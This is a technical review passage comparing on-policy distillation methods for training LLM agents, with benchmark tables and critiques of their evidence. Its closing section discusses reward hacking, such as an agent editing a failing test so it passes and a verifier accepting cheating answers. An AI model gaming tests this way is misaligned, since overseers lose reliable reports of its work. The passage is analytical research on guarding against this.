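*Dense Is Not Enough* measures learnability by the student's support for the teacher's most likely token. Support is the student's probability for that token divided by its probability for its own most likely token, so the maximum is 1. If those probabilities are 0.06 and 0.60, support is 0.1. Where the two models' most likely tokens differed, support rose substantially during training and was still changing between the two later checkpoints. A correction that the student cannot learn early in training may therefore become learnable later.

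To measure a correction's usefulness, the researchers restored a student to a chosen turn and had it continue for three turns, once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher and once without. They then compared the probabilities the teacher assigned to the two continuations. Over 286 such pairs, the KL divergence at the chosen turn barely predicted how much the hint helped, and 37% of the hints didn't help at all. The hint helped most at the turn with the greatest divergence in only a third of the attempts. Whether that is better than chance depends on how many turns each attempt contributed, since a random pick among three would do as well. Sampling noise in the continuations would also weaken any correlation.

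A third test looked at individual tokens in turns where the hint had helped. After one OPD update, the log-probability of the teacher's token rose most where the student's support was low and the teacher was confident, by about five times as much as in any other group. Low support is therefore a poor sign that the student can't learn a token. However, measuring the change in log-probability exaggerates the effect. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, even though a student at 0.002 will still almost never write the token.

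### How LENS-OPD works

Training repeats five steps:

1. The student attempts the task up to a limit on the number of turns. At the standard pace the limit grows by one turn every five training steps, as in a TCOD curriculum. LENS-OPD speeds this up, by at most half, when the student's support at the last permitted turn has improved since the limit last changed, and slows it, by at most half, when support has fallen.
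2. The program finds the turn with the highest average KL divergence.
3. It restores the environment to that turn. The teacher sees the student's proposed action and writes one sentence, which either names the problem and what to do instead or confirms that the action is right. The student then continues from the same state with and without this hint.
4. The program scores both continuations and keeps the hint only if the gain is positive.
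5. If it keeps the hint, the student learns to reproduce its hinted response without seeing the hint. The program also gives more weight to tokens in the original response where the student resisted a confident teacher. All other turns receive ordinary OPD.

The score of a continuation is the teacher's average log-probability for its tokens, and the gain is the difference between the two scores:

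V = (1/n) Σⱼ log π_T(xⱼ | cⱼ)

gain = V(with hint) − V(without hint)

Here xⱼ is a token the student wrote, cⱼ is everything before it, and n is the number of tokens. The formula excludes the response at the chosen turn because it is not part of the continuation. In an invented version of the plate task, the student goes to the sink when given the hint "The plate is still dirty, so wash it first", but goes to a shelf without it. The table treats each later action as one token.

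| | Teacher's probabilities for the next three actions | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| With hint | 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 | −0.23 |
| Without hint | 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 | −0.71 |

The gain is −0.23 − (−0.71) = +0.48, so the program keeps the hint.

LENS-OPD trains the student without the hint to match the hinted student's probabilities, minimizing the forward KL averaged over the tokens of the hinted response. The student thus trains on an action it might never have sampled without the hint, which addresses the problem He and colleagues found. The risk is that the response refers to the hint, which the student will not have. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software agents, describes models that recited such hints or used them to justify later actions, producing text that made no sense once the hint was removed. He and colleagues discard responses that mention the hint, but LENS-OPD's published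 algorithm has no such filter.

### Results on three benchmarks

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The table gives success rates with the standard deviation over five training runs. FutureBridge is an earlier method with a similar test.

| Task and student | Ordinary OPD | TCOD, forward to backward | FutureBridge | LENS-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 36.4 ± 2.3 | 42.6 ± 1.4 | 38.2 ± 4.0 | 47.9 ± 2.2 |
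| ALFWorld, 4B | 42.8 ± 1.3 | 51.7 ± 2.5 | 45.2 ± 3.5 | 52.4 ± 0.3 |
| WebShop, 1.7B | 9.6 ± 5.3 | 7.4 ± 1.3 | 18.2 ± 3.7 | 14.4 ± 5.8 |
| WebShop, 4B | 18.8 ± 0.8 | 20.4 ± 0.8 | 18.8 ± 0.7 | 24.5 ± 0.8 |
| ScienceWorld, 1.7B | 14.3 ± 0.1 | 15.4 ± 0.2 | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 16.9 ± 0.2 |
| ScienceWorld, 4B | 20.5 ± 0.2 | 23.3 ± 0.2 | 26.8 ± 0.3 | 23.4 ± 1.1 |

LENS-OPD beat ordinary OPD in all six cases, though on WebShop with the smaller student the difference is within the spread. Its lead over the length curriculum is less consistent. It is clear for the smaller student in ALFWorld and the larger student in WebShop, but for the larger student it is only 0.7 points in ALFWorld and 0.1 in ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld's partial-credit score, the smaller student did worse with LENS-OPD (35.8) than with ordinary OPD (42.1).

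The ablations used ALFWorld and the smaller student, and the spread over runs was mostly 2 to 4 points.

| Version | Familiar rooms | New rooms | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.6 | 51.3 | 19.5 |
| Fixed growth of the horizon | 37.7 | 40.9 | 16.4 |
| Last turn instead of the most divergent | 37.4 | 45.1 | 13.7 |
| No training on hinted responses | 36.6 | 44.8 | 13.4 |
| Equal token weights | 39.4 | 43.1 | 19.7 |
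| Different wording around the hint | 39.9 | 44.9 | 19.5 |

Every change lowered success in both familiar and new rooms. The change in the last row altered only the final instruction in the student's prompt, from taking the feedback into account to reconsidering the decision, yet it lowered success almost as much as removing a component. Either the method is very sensitive to wording, or these averages vary by chance more than the spread suggests.

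An adaptive horizon may help partly because it grows more slowly. In ScienceWorld, the adaptive limit reached 30 turns near step 200, whereas growing from one turn to 30 at the standard pace would take 145 steps. The researchers did not test a slower fixed schedule.

No version in the table accepts every hint, so the ablations don't show how much the test itself contributes. The best evidence comes from *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called FutureBridge. The method executes a teacher action at the turn where teacher and student disagree most, then lets the student continue for three turns. It trains on that action only if the action raises the share of the student's later tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. Accepting every action lowered success from 74.1% to 71.9% in ALFWorld and from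 66.3% to 64.3% in WebShop, both within the spread. Choosing the turn at random lowered success to 62.3% and 60.3%, so in FutureBridge, finding the right turn mattered much more than filtering the corrections.

### When the teacher's likelihood is the judge

LENS-OPD's test of whether the teacher's guidance is worth following is partly circular, because it relies on the teacher's own probabilities. Suppose that in the plate task the student without the hint goes to the cabinet as if the plate were clean. As in the earlier example, the teacher gives the student's next three actions probabilities of 0.92, 0.96 and 0.63, for an average log-probability of −0.20. That is slightly better than the −0.23 for the student that washes the plate, so the program would reject the hint that could have saved the task. Including the turn of the mistake in the score would fix this case, because the teacher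 gave going to the cabinet a probability of only 0.05. It would not help with an agent that is already in a loop, because the teacher would give each further repeat a high probability.

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, found a related fault in real agents. When their teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, took over at the turns where an untrained student disagreed with it most, it finished the task somewhat more often than the student had, for example 27.5% of the time against 18.6% in ScienceWorld. But when it only scored the student's text, it tolerated hesitation and needless searching, since one more search is reasonable if turns aren't counted. Showing the teacher one of its own successful takeovers lowered the probability it gave to the student's hesitating and searching words about two to three times as much as for the rest of the student's reasoning. A three-turn continuation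 full of harmless delay could therefore pass LENS-OPD's test.

They trained a copy of the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing the takeover, then used it for ordinary OPD. The share of ALFWorld attempts in which a 4-billion-parameter student ran out of turns fell from 34.3% to 19.5%, and its success rate rose from 65.8% to 81.9%. This is strong evidence that the original likelihoods left out something important to success.

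*Dense Is Not Enough* does not compare its gain with whether the agent then completed the task. Success rates rose after training, but this is only indirect support because the method also changes the horizon and the token weights. Chen and colleagues partly checked the link to outcomes. In 1,000 failed attempts, they replaced the student's action with the teacher's at the turn where the two disagreed most, then let the student finish. The outcome improved in 30.9% of attempts, compared with 5.7% for a random turn. In the 500 attempts with graded scores, 19.0% got worse. By final outcome, disagreement is a good way to find candidate turns, although it barely predicted the gain in the 286 pairs. Chen and colleagues executed a teacher action and counted the final outcome, whereas the experiment with the 286 pairs used a hint and scored three turns by likelihood.

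After the replacement, the share of later student tokens that the teacher preferred also rose, from 25.5% to 28.2%. *UOPD* likewise reports gains in both success and teacher approval in ALFWorld. One teacher action at a turn where the teacher had low confidence in the student raised success from about 14% to 26%, compared with 16% for a random turn, and the teacher became more confident in the student's later actions. Approval and success therefore rise together on average, but neither result shows that approval can separate good corrections from bad ones, as the test requires.

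When Zhao and Yu independently tested FutureBridge using its public code, it scored below ordinary OPD in 7 of 12 combinations of models and tasks, often by small margins. A single pair of continuations is also a noisy measure of a correction's benefit. Chen and colleagues show that if a correction has no true benefit, the chance of an apparent gain of at least m, averaged over K pairs, is at most exp(−Km²/2). For m = 0.1, this upper limit is 99.5% with one pair, and reducing it to 5% would take about 600 pairs. The real error rate is probably far below this worst case.

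Other methods judge a correction by its results. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights each teacher action by its effect on the student's expected reward. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher either continue from a student's error on a mathematics problem or go back and try again, then compared the success rates. Disagreement between the models did not help predict which option was better (AUROC 0.39). The study covers only 99 clear cases, and training with these comparisons used about three times as many teacher tokens.

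A similar check on LENS-OPD is feasible. Running both branches of each of the 286 pairs to the end of the task 16 times would take 9,152 attempts, a little over twice as many as a training run of 250 steps with 16 attempts per step.

### Extra attempts and restored environments

The test adds a hint and two short continuations to each attempt, and the program may have to replay all the earlier actions for each continuation. If the chosen turn is the twelfth, replaying 11 actions for each branch takes 22 actions, and the new responses and continuations take another 8. The total equals the number of actions in a full 30-turn attempt, but the student has to generate only the last 8.

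*Dense Is Not Enough* gives no training times, but FutureBridge's give some idea of how much time the test adds. On eight GPUs, a training step in ALFWorld for a 1.7-billion-parameter student took 417 seconds with the test and 296 seconds with the same curriculum but no test. For a 4-billion-parameter student, it took 578 and 501 seconds. Even with the test, steps were faster than in ordinary OPD for both students, because the curriculum shortens the student's part of each attempt.

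Slow environments can also prevent the test from finishing. On WebShop, LENS-OPD completed both continuations in only 760 of 3,165 recorded attempts with the smaller student and 778 of 3,245 with the larger one. The rest failed mostly because of timeouts. About three quarters of the attempts therefore produced no gain to judge, so much of the improvement on WebShop must have come from other parts of the method. Where both continuations finished, the average gain was about 0.07, which means the hint raised the teacher's probability for each token by roughly 7%.

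All three benchmarks let a program restart a task and repeat the same actions to reach the same state. A developer can often do this for software repair by copying the files and the machine's settings. An agent that sends email or buys from a live shop cannot undo those actions, and a website may return different pages the second time. Training such an agent this way would require a simulator, and the measured gains would be trustworthy only to the extent that the simulator accurately imitates the real service.

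## Combining token-level guidance with the final outcome in agent training

LENS-OPD and FutureBridge use the teacher's own probabilities to evaluate a correction. A teacher's token scores are dense but can be wrong, so several methods from 2026 also train agents on an outcome reward, which is sparse but more directly tied to success.

The outcome signal usually comes from GRPO, which runs a group of attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the advantage

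A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where R is the attempt's reward. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its tokens get +2.65 and the tokens of the other seven get −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing. A teacher's token scores still provide a signal in that case, which matters most for weak students on hard tasks.

### Adding, rescaling and shifting

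Let r be a token's log-ratio reward. There are three common ways to combine it with A:

- **Adding:** score = A + λr, where λ sets the strength of the teacher's signal. PRIME does this with a learned scorer in place of a teacher.
- **Rescaling:** score = A × m, where m is a positive number that depends on r.
- **Shifting:** score = κr + ρA, where κ falls and ρ rises during training.

The plate task shows how they differ. Going to the cabinet had a log-ratio of −2.64. Suppose this penalty comes from a hint to the teacher that plates must be washed before they are stored. If the task requires a clean plate, the hint is right and the attempt fails. If the task only requires a plate in the cabinet, the hint is wrong and the attempt succeeds. The table uses an advantage of −1 for the failure and +1 for the success. The rescaling rule is m = 2σ(r) for a success and m = 2σ(−r) for a failure, where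 σ is the logistic function.

| Score for going to the cabinet | Hint right, attempt fails | Hint wrong, attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | −1 | +1 |
| Adding, λ = 0.5 | −2.32 | −0.32 |
| Rescaling | −1.87 | +0.13 |

If token-level guidance is added to the outcome signal, a bad hint can make the student avoid an action that worked. Using the guidance to rescale the outcome signal can't flip its sign, but it also can't help when all attempts fail, because the outcome signal is then zero. Gradually shifting weight from the guidance to the outcome makes training start close to ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD) and end close to outcome-only training.

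### When the model is its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees privileged information, such as a worked solution or a hint. Training minimizes

KL(π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₍<ₜ₎))

at each position, where x is the problem, y₍<ₜ₎ is the student's text so far and c is the privileged information. No larger model is necessary, and the two copies split text into tokens the same way. The danger is that the student learns to write as if it had c, which it won't have in use.

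In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how privileged information changes a model's reasoning. They tested R1-Distill-7B on 100 mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time, and counted how often it used ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words |
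|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that can see the solution is likely to express less uncertainty in its reasoning. To test whether this affects training, the team fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct answers. The original model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024. A copy trained on answers written without help scored 51.0%, while one trained on answers written with the full solution in view scored 20.2%.

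On-policy training did similar damage. A self-distillation method called SDPO lowered the model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% when the teacher, but not the student, saw the full solution, while GRPO raised the score slightly. Giving the teacher the solution without its reasoning made the drop in score smaller. Updating the teacher along with the student increased the damage, since the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.

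Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of expressed uncertainty, because expressing uncertainty helps a model notice a mistake and try something else. To test this, they penalized the ten words during GRPO training, even in correct answers. Accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This supports their explanation, but the penalty also shortened the answers, so the test doesn't separate the effect of expressing less uncertainty from the effect of reasoning less in general. In the table, the number of uncertainty words falls by a factor of about 21, and shorter answers account for a factor of 7.

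Self-distillation works well when the test resembles the training. One earlier success was on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. In mathematics, SDPO learned quickly when trained on up to 128 problems, and its answers were up to eight times shorter, but it fell behind GRPO when trained on 512. ALFWorld tests agents in unfamiliar rooms but on the same six types of task as in training, so good results there may not show whether self-distillation harms performance on other types of task.

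### Trusting approval more than rejection

Agents have done badly with self-distillation alone. In *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher short written "skills", general instructions for a type of task. Without an outcome reward, a 3-billion-parameter student reached 28.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 75.0% for GRPO. On Search-QA, a collection of seven question-answering sets that require a search engine, its accuracy fell from 31.7% to zero.

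Their method, SDAR, treats positive and negative log-ratios differently. A positive one means that the skill supports something the student already does, so reinforcing it is fairly safe. A negative one may mean that the student made a mistake, but it may also mean that the program retrieved an irrelevant or incomplete skill, that the teacher misapplied a good one, or that the attempt drifted into a situation the skill doesn't cover. In the plate example, a rejection based on the washing hint is useful in one task and wrong in the other.

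More than half of the tokens in a preliminary study had negative log-ratios. As with Fu's mostly negative scores, that alone doesn't show that the skills were poor.

SDAR passes each log-ratio through a gate:

g = σ(βr), with β = 5

A log-ratio r of +0.5 gives a gate g of 0.92, zero gives 0.50, and −0.5 gives 0.08. The training loss is the GRPO loss plus 0.01 times the average of g × r. The gate and the teacher's probability stay fixed during the update, so the extra term effectively adds 0.01g to each token's advantage.

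This extra term is never negative, so a rejected token gets a smaller upward push rather than a downward one. Its probability can still fall if its alternatives get larger pushes. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two actions, while the teacher assigns 0.3 and 0.7. Their gates are 0.03 and 0.94, so over many rollouts probability shifts from the first action to the second.

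The table compares SDAR with outcome-only training and with ungated mixing, which adds the distillation loss with the same weight on every token. The figures are success rates for ALFWorld and WebShop and accuracy for Search-QA.

| Task and student | Outcome alone | Ungated mixing | SDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 46.1 | 32.0 | 53.9 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 75.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 81.2 | 80.4 | 85.9 |
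| WebShop, 1.7B | 38.3 | 38.3 | 58.6 |
| WebShop, 3B | 63.3 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| WebShop, 7B | 72.6 | 76.5 | 82.8 |
| Search-QA, 1.7B | 40.8 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| Search-QA, 3B | 36.4 | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| Search-QA, 7B | 42.0 | 47.0 | 49.0 |

SDAR beat outcome-only training in all nine cases, but ungated mixing did slightly better than SDAR in two. The Search-QA gains with the larger students depend heavily on Bamboogle, one of the seven question sets. On that set, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 26.4% with GRPO, below the untrained model's 59.7%. Without Bamboogle, SDAR's average gain falls from 7.0 points to 1.5.

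The ungated baseline may also be weaker than its name suggests. Lu and colleagues list β = 0 for it, which would give every token a gate of 0.5. Raising the probability of all the student's own samples equally gives a gradient that averages to zero, for the same reason that past rewards drop out of the sequence-level gradient. If the run used this loss, it added noise and carried very little of the teacher's preferences, so SDAR's lead is weaker evidence for treating rejections cautiously.

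Better skills produced larger gains, as the argument implies. With the 7-billion-parameter student, skills chosen by keyword raised ALFWorld success by 4.7 points over GRPO, while randomly chosen skills raised it by 1.9. On WebShop, the gains were 10.2 points with keyword matching and 1.0 with random skills. The random skills did no visible harm, as the gate is designed to ensure. Raising the weight of the distillation loss from 0.01 to 0.1 caused a severe decline.

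### Scoring actions or runs of tokens

SDAR separately scores every token the agent writes. *StepOPSD* (Zhang, Lin and Wu, 2026) limits the teacher's influence to the parts of an attempt that act on the environment. In ALFWorld, that means the text of each command but not the reasoning before it. The teacher is a recent copy of the student, refreshed every ten training steps. If an attempt fails, the teacher receives the first successful attempt from the same group. If the whole group fails, it receives only the attempt's outcome.

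StepOPSD rescales the outcome advantage:

score = A × [(1 − λ) + λw]

Here w is the value 2σ(±r) from the plate example, limited to between 1 − α and 1 + α. With λ and α both at 0.2, going to the cabinet in the failed attempt has w = 1.87, which the limit reduces to 1.2, so its score is −1.04. An action with a log-ratio of +0.12 has w = 0.94 and scores −0.99. A further normalization gives every action the same total reshaping, so long actions don't dominate.

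The teacher can therefore never override the outcome, and before that normalization it can change a token's advantage by at most 4%. In the best run with the 3-billion-parameter student, which used α = 0.05, the limit was 1%. The reshaping also fades to zero by step 50 of 150.

Lv, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PCSD*, take the opposite approach and look at a wider stretch of text. Their concern is that a single token's log-ratio may be high by chance, so they trust approval only if it persists over the next few tokens. For a window of N tokens, the average log-ratio is

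r̄ᵢ = (rᵢ + 0.8rᵢ₊₁ + 0.8²rᵢ₊₂ + …) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …)

PCSD averages log-ratios over a short window and an eight-token window, then blends the two, relying more on the longer window where the log-ratios vary a lot. It replaces SDAR's gate with a token weight of σ(5r̄), where r̄ is the blended average, and reduces the weight further if approval is falling across the window. In an invented example with a four-token window, the log-ratios +0.8, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4 average about 0.01, so the first token gets a weight of 0.51 before that reduction, compared with 0.98 under SDAR's gate. Four log-ratios of +0.4 give a weight of 0.88.

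The window also lets a token's score reflect what follows it, much like the discount factor that Fu and colleagues tested, but over only a few words. But an agent's important choice may be a single token, such as "sink" instead of "cabinet", and averaging dilutes the teacher's score for that token.

The next table gives ALFWorld success rates.

| Training | 1.7B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|
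| Outcome alone | 46.1 | 75.0 |
| SDAR | 53.9 | 84.4 |
| StepOPSD, best setting | 56.3 | 83.6 |
| PCSD | 59.4 | 90.6 |

With the larger student, PCSD's score fell to 82.8 with one-token windows and to 88.3 with a fixed window of four. In unfamiliar rooms, PCSD reached 86.7%, SDAR 72.7% and outcome-only training 70.9%. On WebShop, PCSD and SDAR had equal success whichever student was used, so the wider window brought no gain.

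These comparisons are less controlled than they look in the table. The scores for SDAR and outcome-only training in Lv and colleagues' ALFWorld table match those of Lu and colleagues in every category, so they may not come from new runs. The methods were also tested on different mixes of tasks. SDAR scored 62.5% and PCSD 63.6% on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, and those scores can't both come from the same small number of tasks. Nearly all the overall scores fit a test of 128 tasks, where PCSD's lead over SDAR is seven or eight tasks.

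StepOPSD's row reports the best of two settings for the smaller student and the best of three for the larger. Two of the larger student's settings limited the change in advantage to 1%, yet they scored 73.4 and 83.6. Such a large gap between similar settings suggests that chance plays a big part. On Search-QA, the larger student's best setting averages 44.5 across the seven sets, practically the same as ungated mixing.

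SDAR and PCSD also keep the teacher's influence very small when the outcome provides a signal, since they add at most 0.01 to advantages that are often close to 1 in size. They may help mainly in groups where every attempt has the same result and the outcome advantage is zero. StepOPSD can't help in these groups because it only multiplies that advantage. None of the three papers separates these groups from the rest in its main results, though doing so would be a simple way to find out where the gains come from.

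### Moving from the teacher to the reward

Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, use a separate, larger teacher and give it much more influence at the start. Their reasoning is that a weak student learns fastest by imitation, but imitation stops helping as the student approaches the teacher. ATOD's score for each token is

score = κ(s) × w × r + ρ(s) × A

where s is the training step and w is a weight for the turn. Over a set number of steps, κ falls in a straight line to a small positive value and ρ rises in a straight line. The program doesn't measure how close the student is to the teacher, so a fast learner and a slow one follow the same schedule.

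The turn weight combines two measures, each rescaled from 0 to 1 within the attempt. One is the disagreement between the two models, d, and the other is the student's uncertainty, h:

w = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − h)

A turn with d = 0.1 and h = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.82, while a turn with both at 0.1 gets 0.19. The weight includes uncertainty because the gap between the models was small in late turns even though the student was still unsure there. TurnOPD had also found that small gaps in late turns were misleading.

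The following scores are average success rates over ALFWorld, WebShop and Search-QA. The two smaller students learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher and the largest from a 30-billion-parameter one. Both teachers were trained with GRPO.

| Student | Outcome alone | SDAR | OPD alone | ATOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 33.2 | 25.4 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| 1.7B | 40.3 | 41.9 | 64.9 | 71.6 |
| 4B | 68.9 | 64.4 | 68.1 | 71.1 |

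For the small students, OPD alone provides most of the gain over outcome-only training, so the gain comes mostly from having a good teacher. Adding the reward brought another 2.9 to 6.7 points. For the largest student, ATOD beat outcome-only training by only 2.1 points on average and did worse on WebShop (78.9% against 82.0%). These comparisons don't include the resources used to train the teachers.

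ATOD's students outscored their teachers on ALFWorld and WebShop, but not on Search-QA. This fits the idea that the reward lets a student go beyond imitation, though the smallest student also beat its teacher on WebShop with OPD alone.

The table also includes another team's test of SDAR. SDAR had a higher average score than outcome-only training only with the 1.7-billion-parameter student. On WebShop, the smallest student scored 8.6% with SDAR and 29.7% without it. SDAR's benefit evidently depends on the model or the training set-up.

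Replacing the schedule with constant weights lowered ATOD's average over ALFWorld and WebShop from 83.9 to 74.1. Much of that loss came from the smallest student on WebShop, whose score fell from 86.7% to 49.2%. The other five combinations of student and benchmark lost an average of 4.2 points. Switching abruptly from OPD to GRPO after 80 steps also worked less well than changing gradually. Giving all turns equal weight lowered the score by 3.1 points.

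### Plausible answers that leave out evidence

Token scores can also fail because the input is long, even if the student's answer is short. *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* (2026) studies questions about long documents, where a good answer has to collect facts from many places. An answer that omits some of these facts can read as well as a complete one, and the teacher may still assign a high probability to each of its tokens.

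The researchers had Qwen3-8B write eight answers to each question. A verifier graded the answers, for example by the share of required items each contained. The researchers then took pairs of answers with different grades and checked how often the worse answer had the higher average log-ratio.

| Task | Input under 8,000 tokens | Input of 32,000–64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from several tables | 40.6% | 64.0% |
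| Finding all relevant items | 35.2% | 60.2% |

On the longest inputs, the teacher's scores favoured the worse answer more than half the time, which is more often than random scores would. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. But the teacher may not be the only cause, since the log-ratio also depends on the student's probabilities, and the student was using a technique to extend its context window beyond its normal length.

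The proposed repair, group-calibrated OPD, measures the disagreement between teacher and verifier and adds a correction. For each answer in a group it computes

ρ = z(R) − z(s)

where R is the verifier's grade, s is the average log-ratio, and z rescales each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group. It then adds 0.1 × c × ρ to every token's log-ratio. The factor c lies between 0 and 2 and is larger for tokens with higher log-ratios than the rest of the answer.

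Suppose a complete answer has a grade of 1.0 and an average log-ratio of −0.30, while an incomplete one has 0.4 and −0.10. With only two answers in the group, the rescaled values are +1 and −1 for the grades and −1 and +1 for the log-ratios, so ρ is +2 for the complete answer and −2 for the incomplete one. If c is 1 throughout, the average log-ratio becomes −0.10 for the complete answer and −0.30 for the incomplete one, so the complete answer now scores higher. If the teacher and verifier had already ranked the two answers the same way, ρ would have been zero, whereas simply adding the verifier's grade would have widened the gap between their scores.

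Across five long-document tests, the correction raised the average from 39.3 to 40.5 for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 43.6 to 44.7 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Adding the rescaled grade directly gave the larger student an average of 44.2. Nearly all the improvement from the correction came on CorpusQA, which requires combining information across a collection of documents. The smaller student gained 5.8 points there and nothing on average across the other four tests. This fits the diagnosis, but it also means the correction helps with a narrow kind of task.

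When the verifier gives every answer in a group the same grade, the method reverts to ordinary OPD. This probably happens often, since 83% of the training questions belonged to two types that the verifier graded only as right or wrong.

### When the outcome is missing or wrong

Many real tasks, such as writing a report or advising a customer, have no verifier, meaning a program that can check the result. Without one, StepOPSD has no advantage to rescale, and SDAR and PCSD become self-distillation alone, which did badly in Lu and colleagues' experiments. ATOD becomes OPD with turn weights, and OPD alone reached average success rates of 65–68% in Tan and colleagues' experiments. But the teachers in those experiments had learned the tasks from outcome rewards. A developer without a verifier would need a teacher trained on a closely related task that has one, or trained on human judgements.

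An outcome reward can also be wrong. Even *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* graded its few summarization tasks by their overlap with a reference text, which a student can raise by copying likely phrases. In software repair, an agent might make a failing test pass by editing the test. Suppose this attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the teacher gives the edit a very low probability, with a log-ratio of −6. At its default settings, StepOPSD could lower the score only to 0.96 before normalization. SDAR would leave it at about 1 because its gate is nearly closed. Adding the log-ratio with a weight of λ = 0.5 would give −2 and discourage the edit.

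These safeguards against teacher errors still leave the student exposed when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier accepts a cheating answer that the teacher scored low, Group-calibrated OPD would treat the low score as a mistake and raise it. StepOPSD could even spread the exploit, since it shows the teacher a "successful" attempt, which may be the one that cheated, when scoring the failed ones.

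Giving the teacher more weight does not fully solve the problem either, because the teacher may have learned the same exploit and may give a low probability to a legitimate solution that is better than its own. Developers could at least use large disagreements on high-reward attempts to choose which attempts to inspect by hand or run against hidden tests. The main experiments with these methods all assume a reliable verifier. Repeating them with a checker that consistently accepts one kind of failed attempt, like the one Egashira and colleagues used in arithmetic, would show how much protection the token scores provide.
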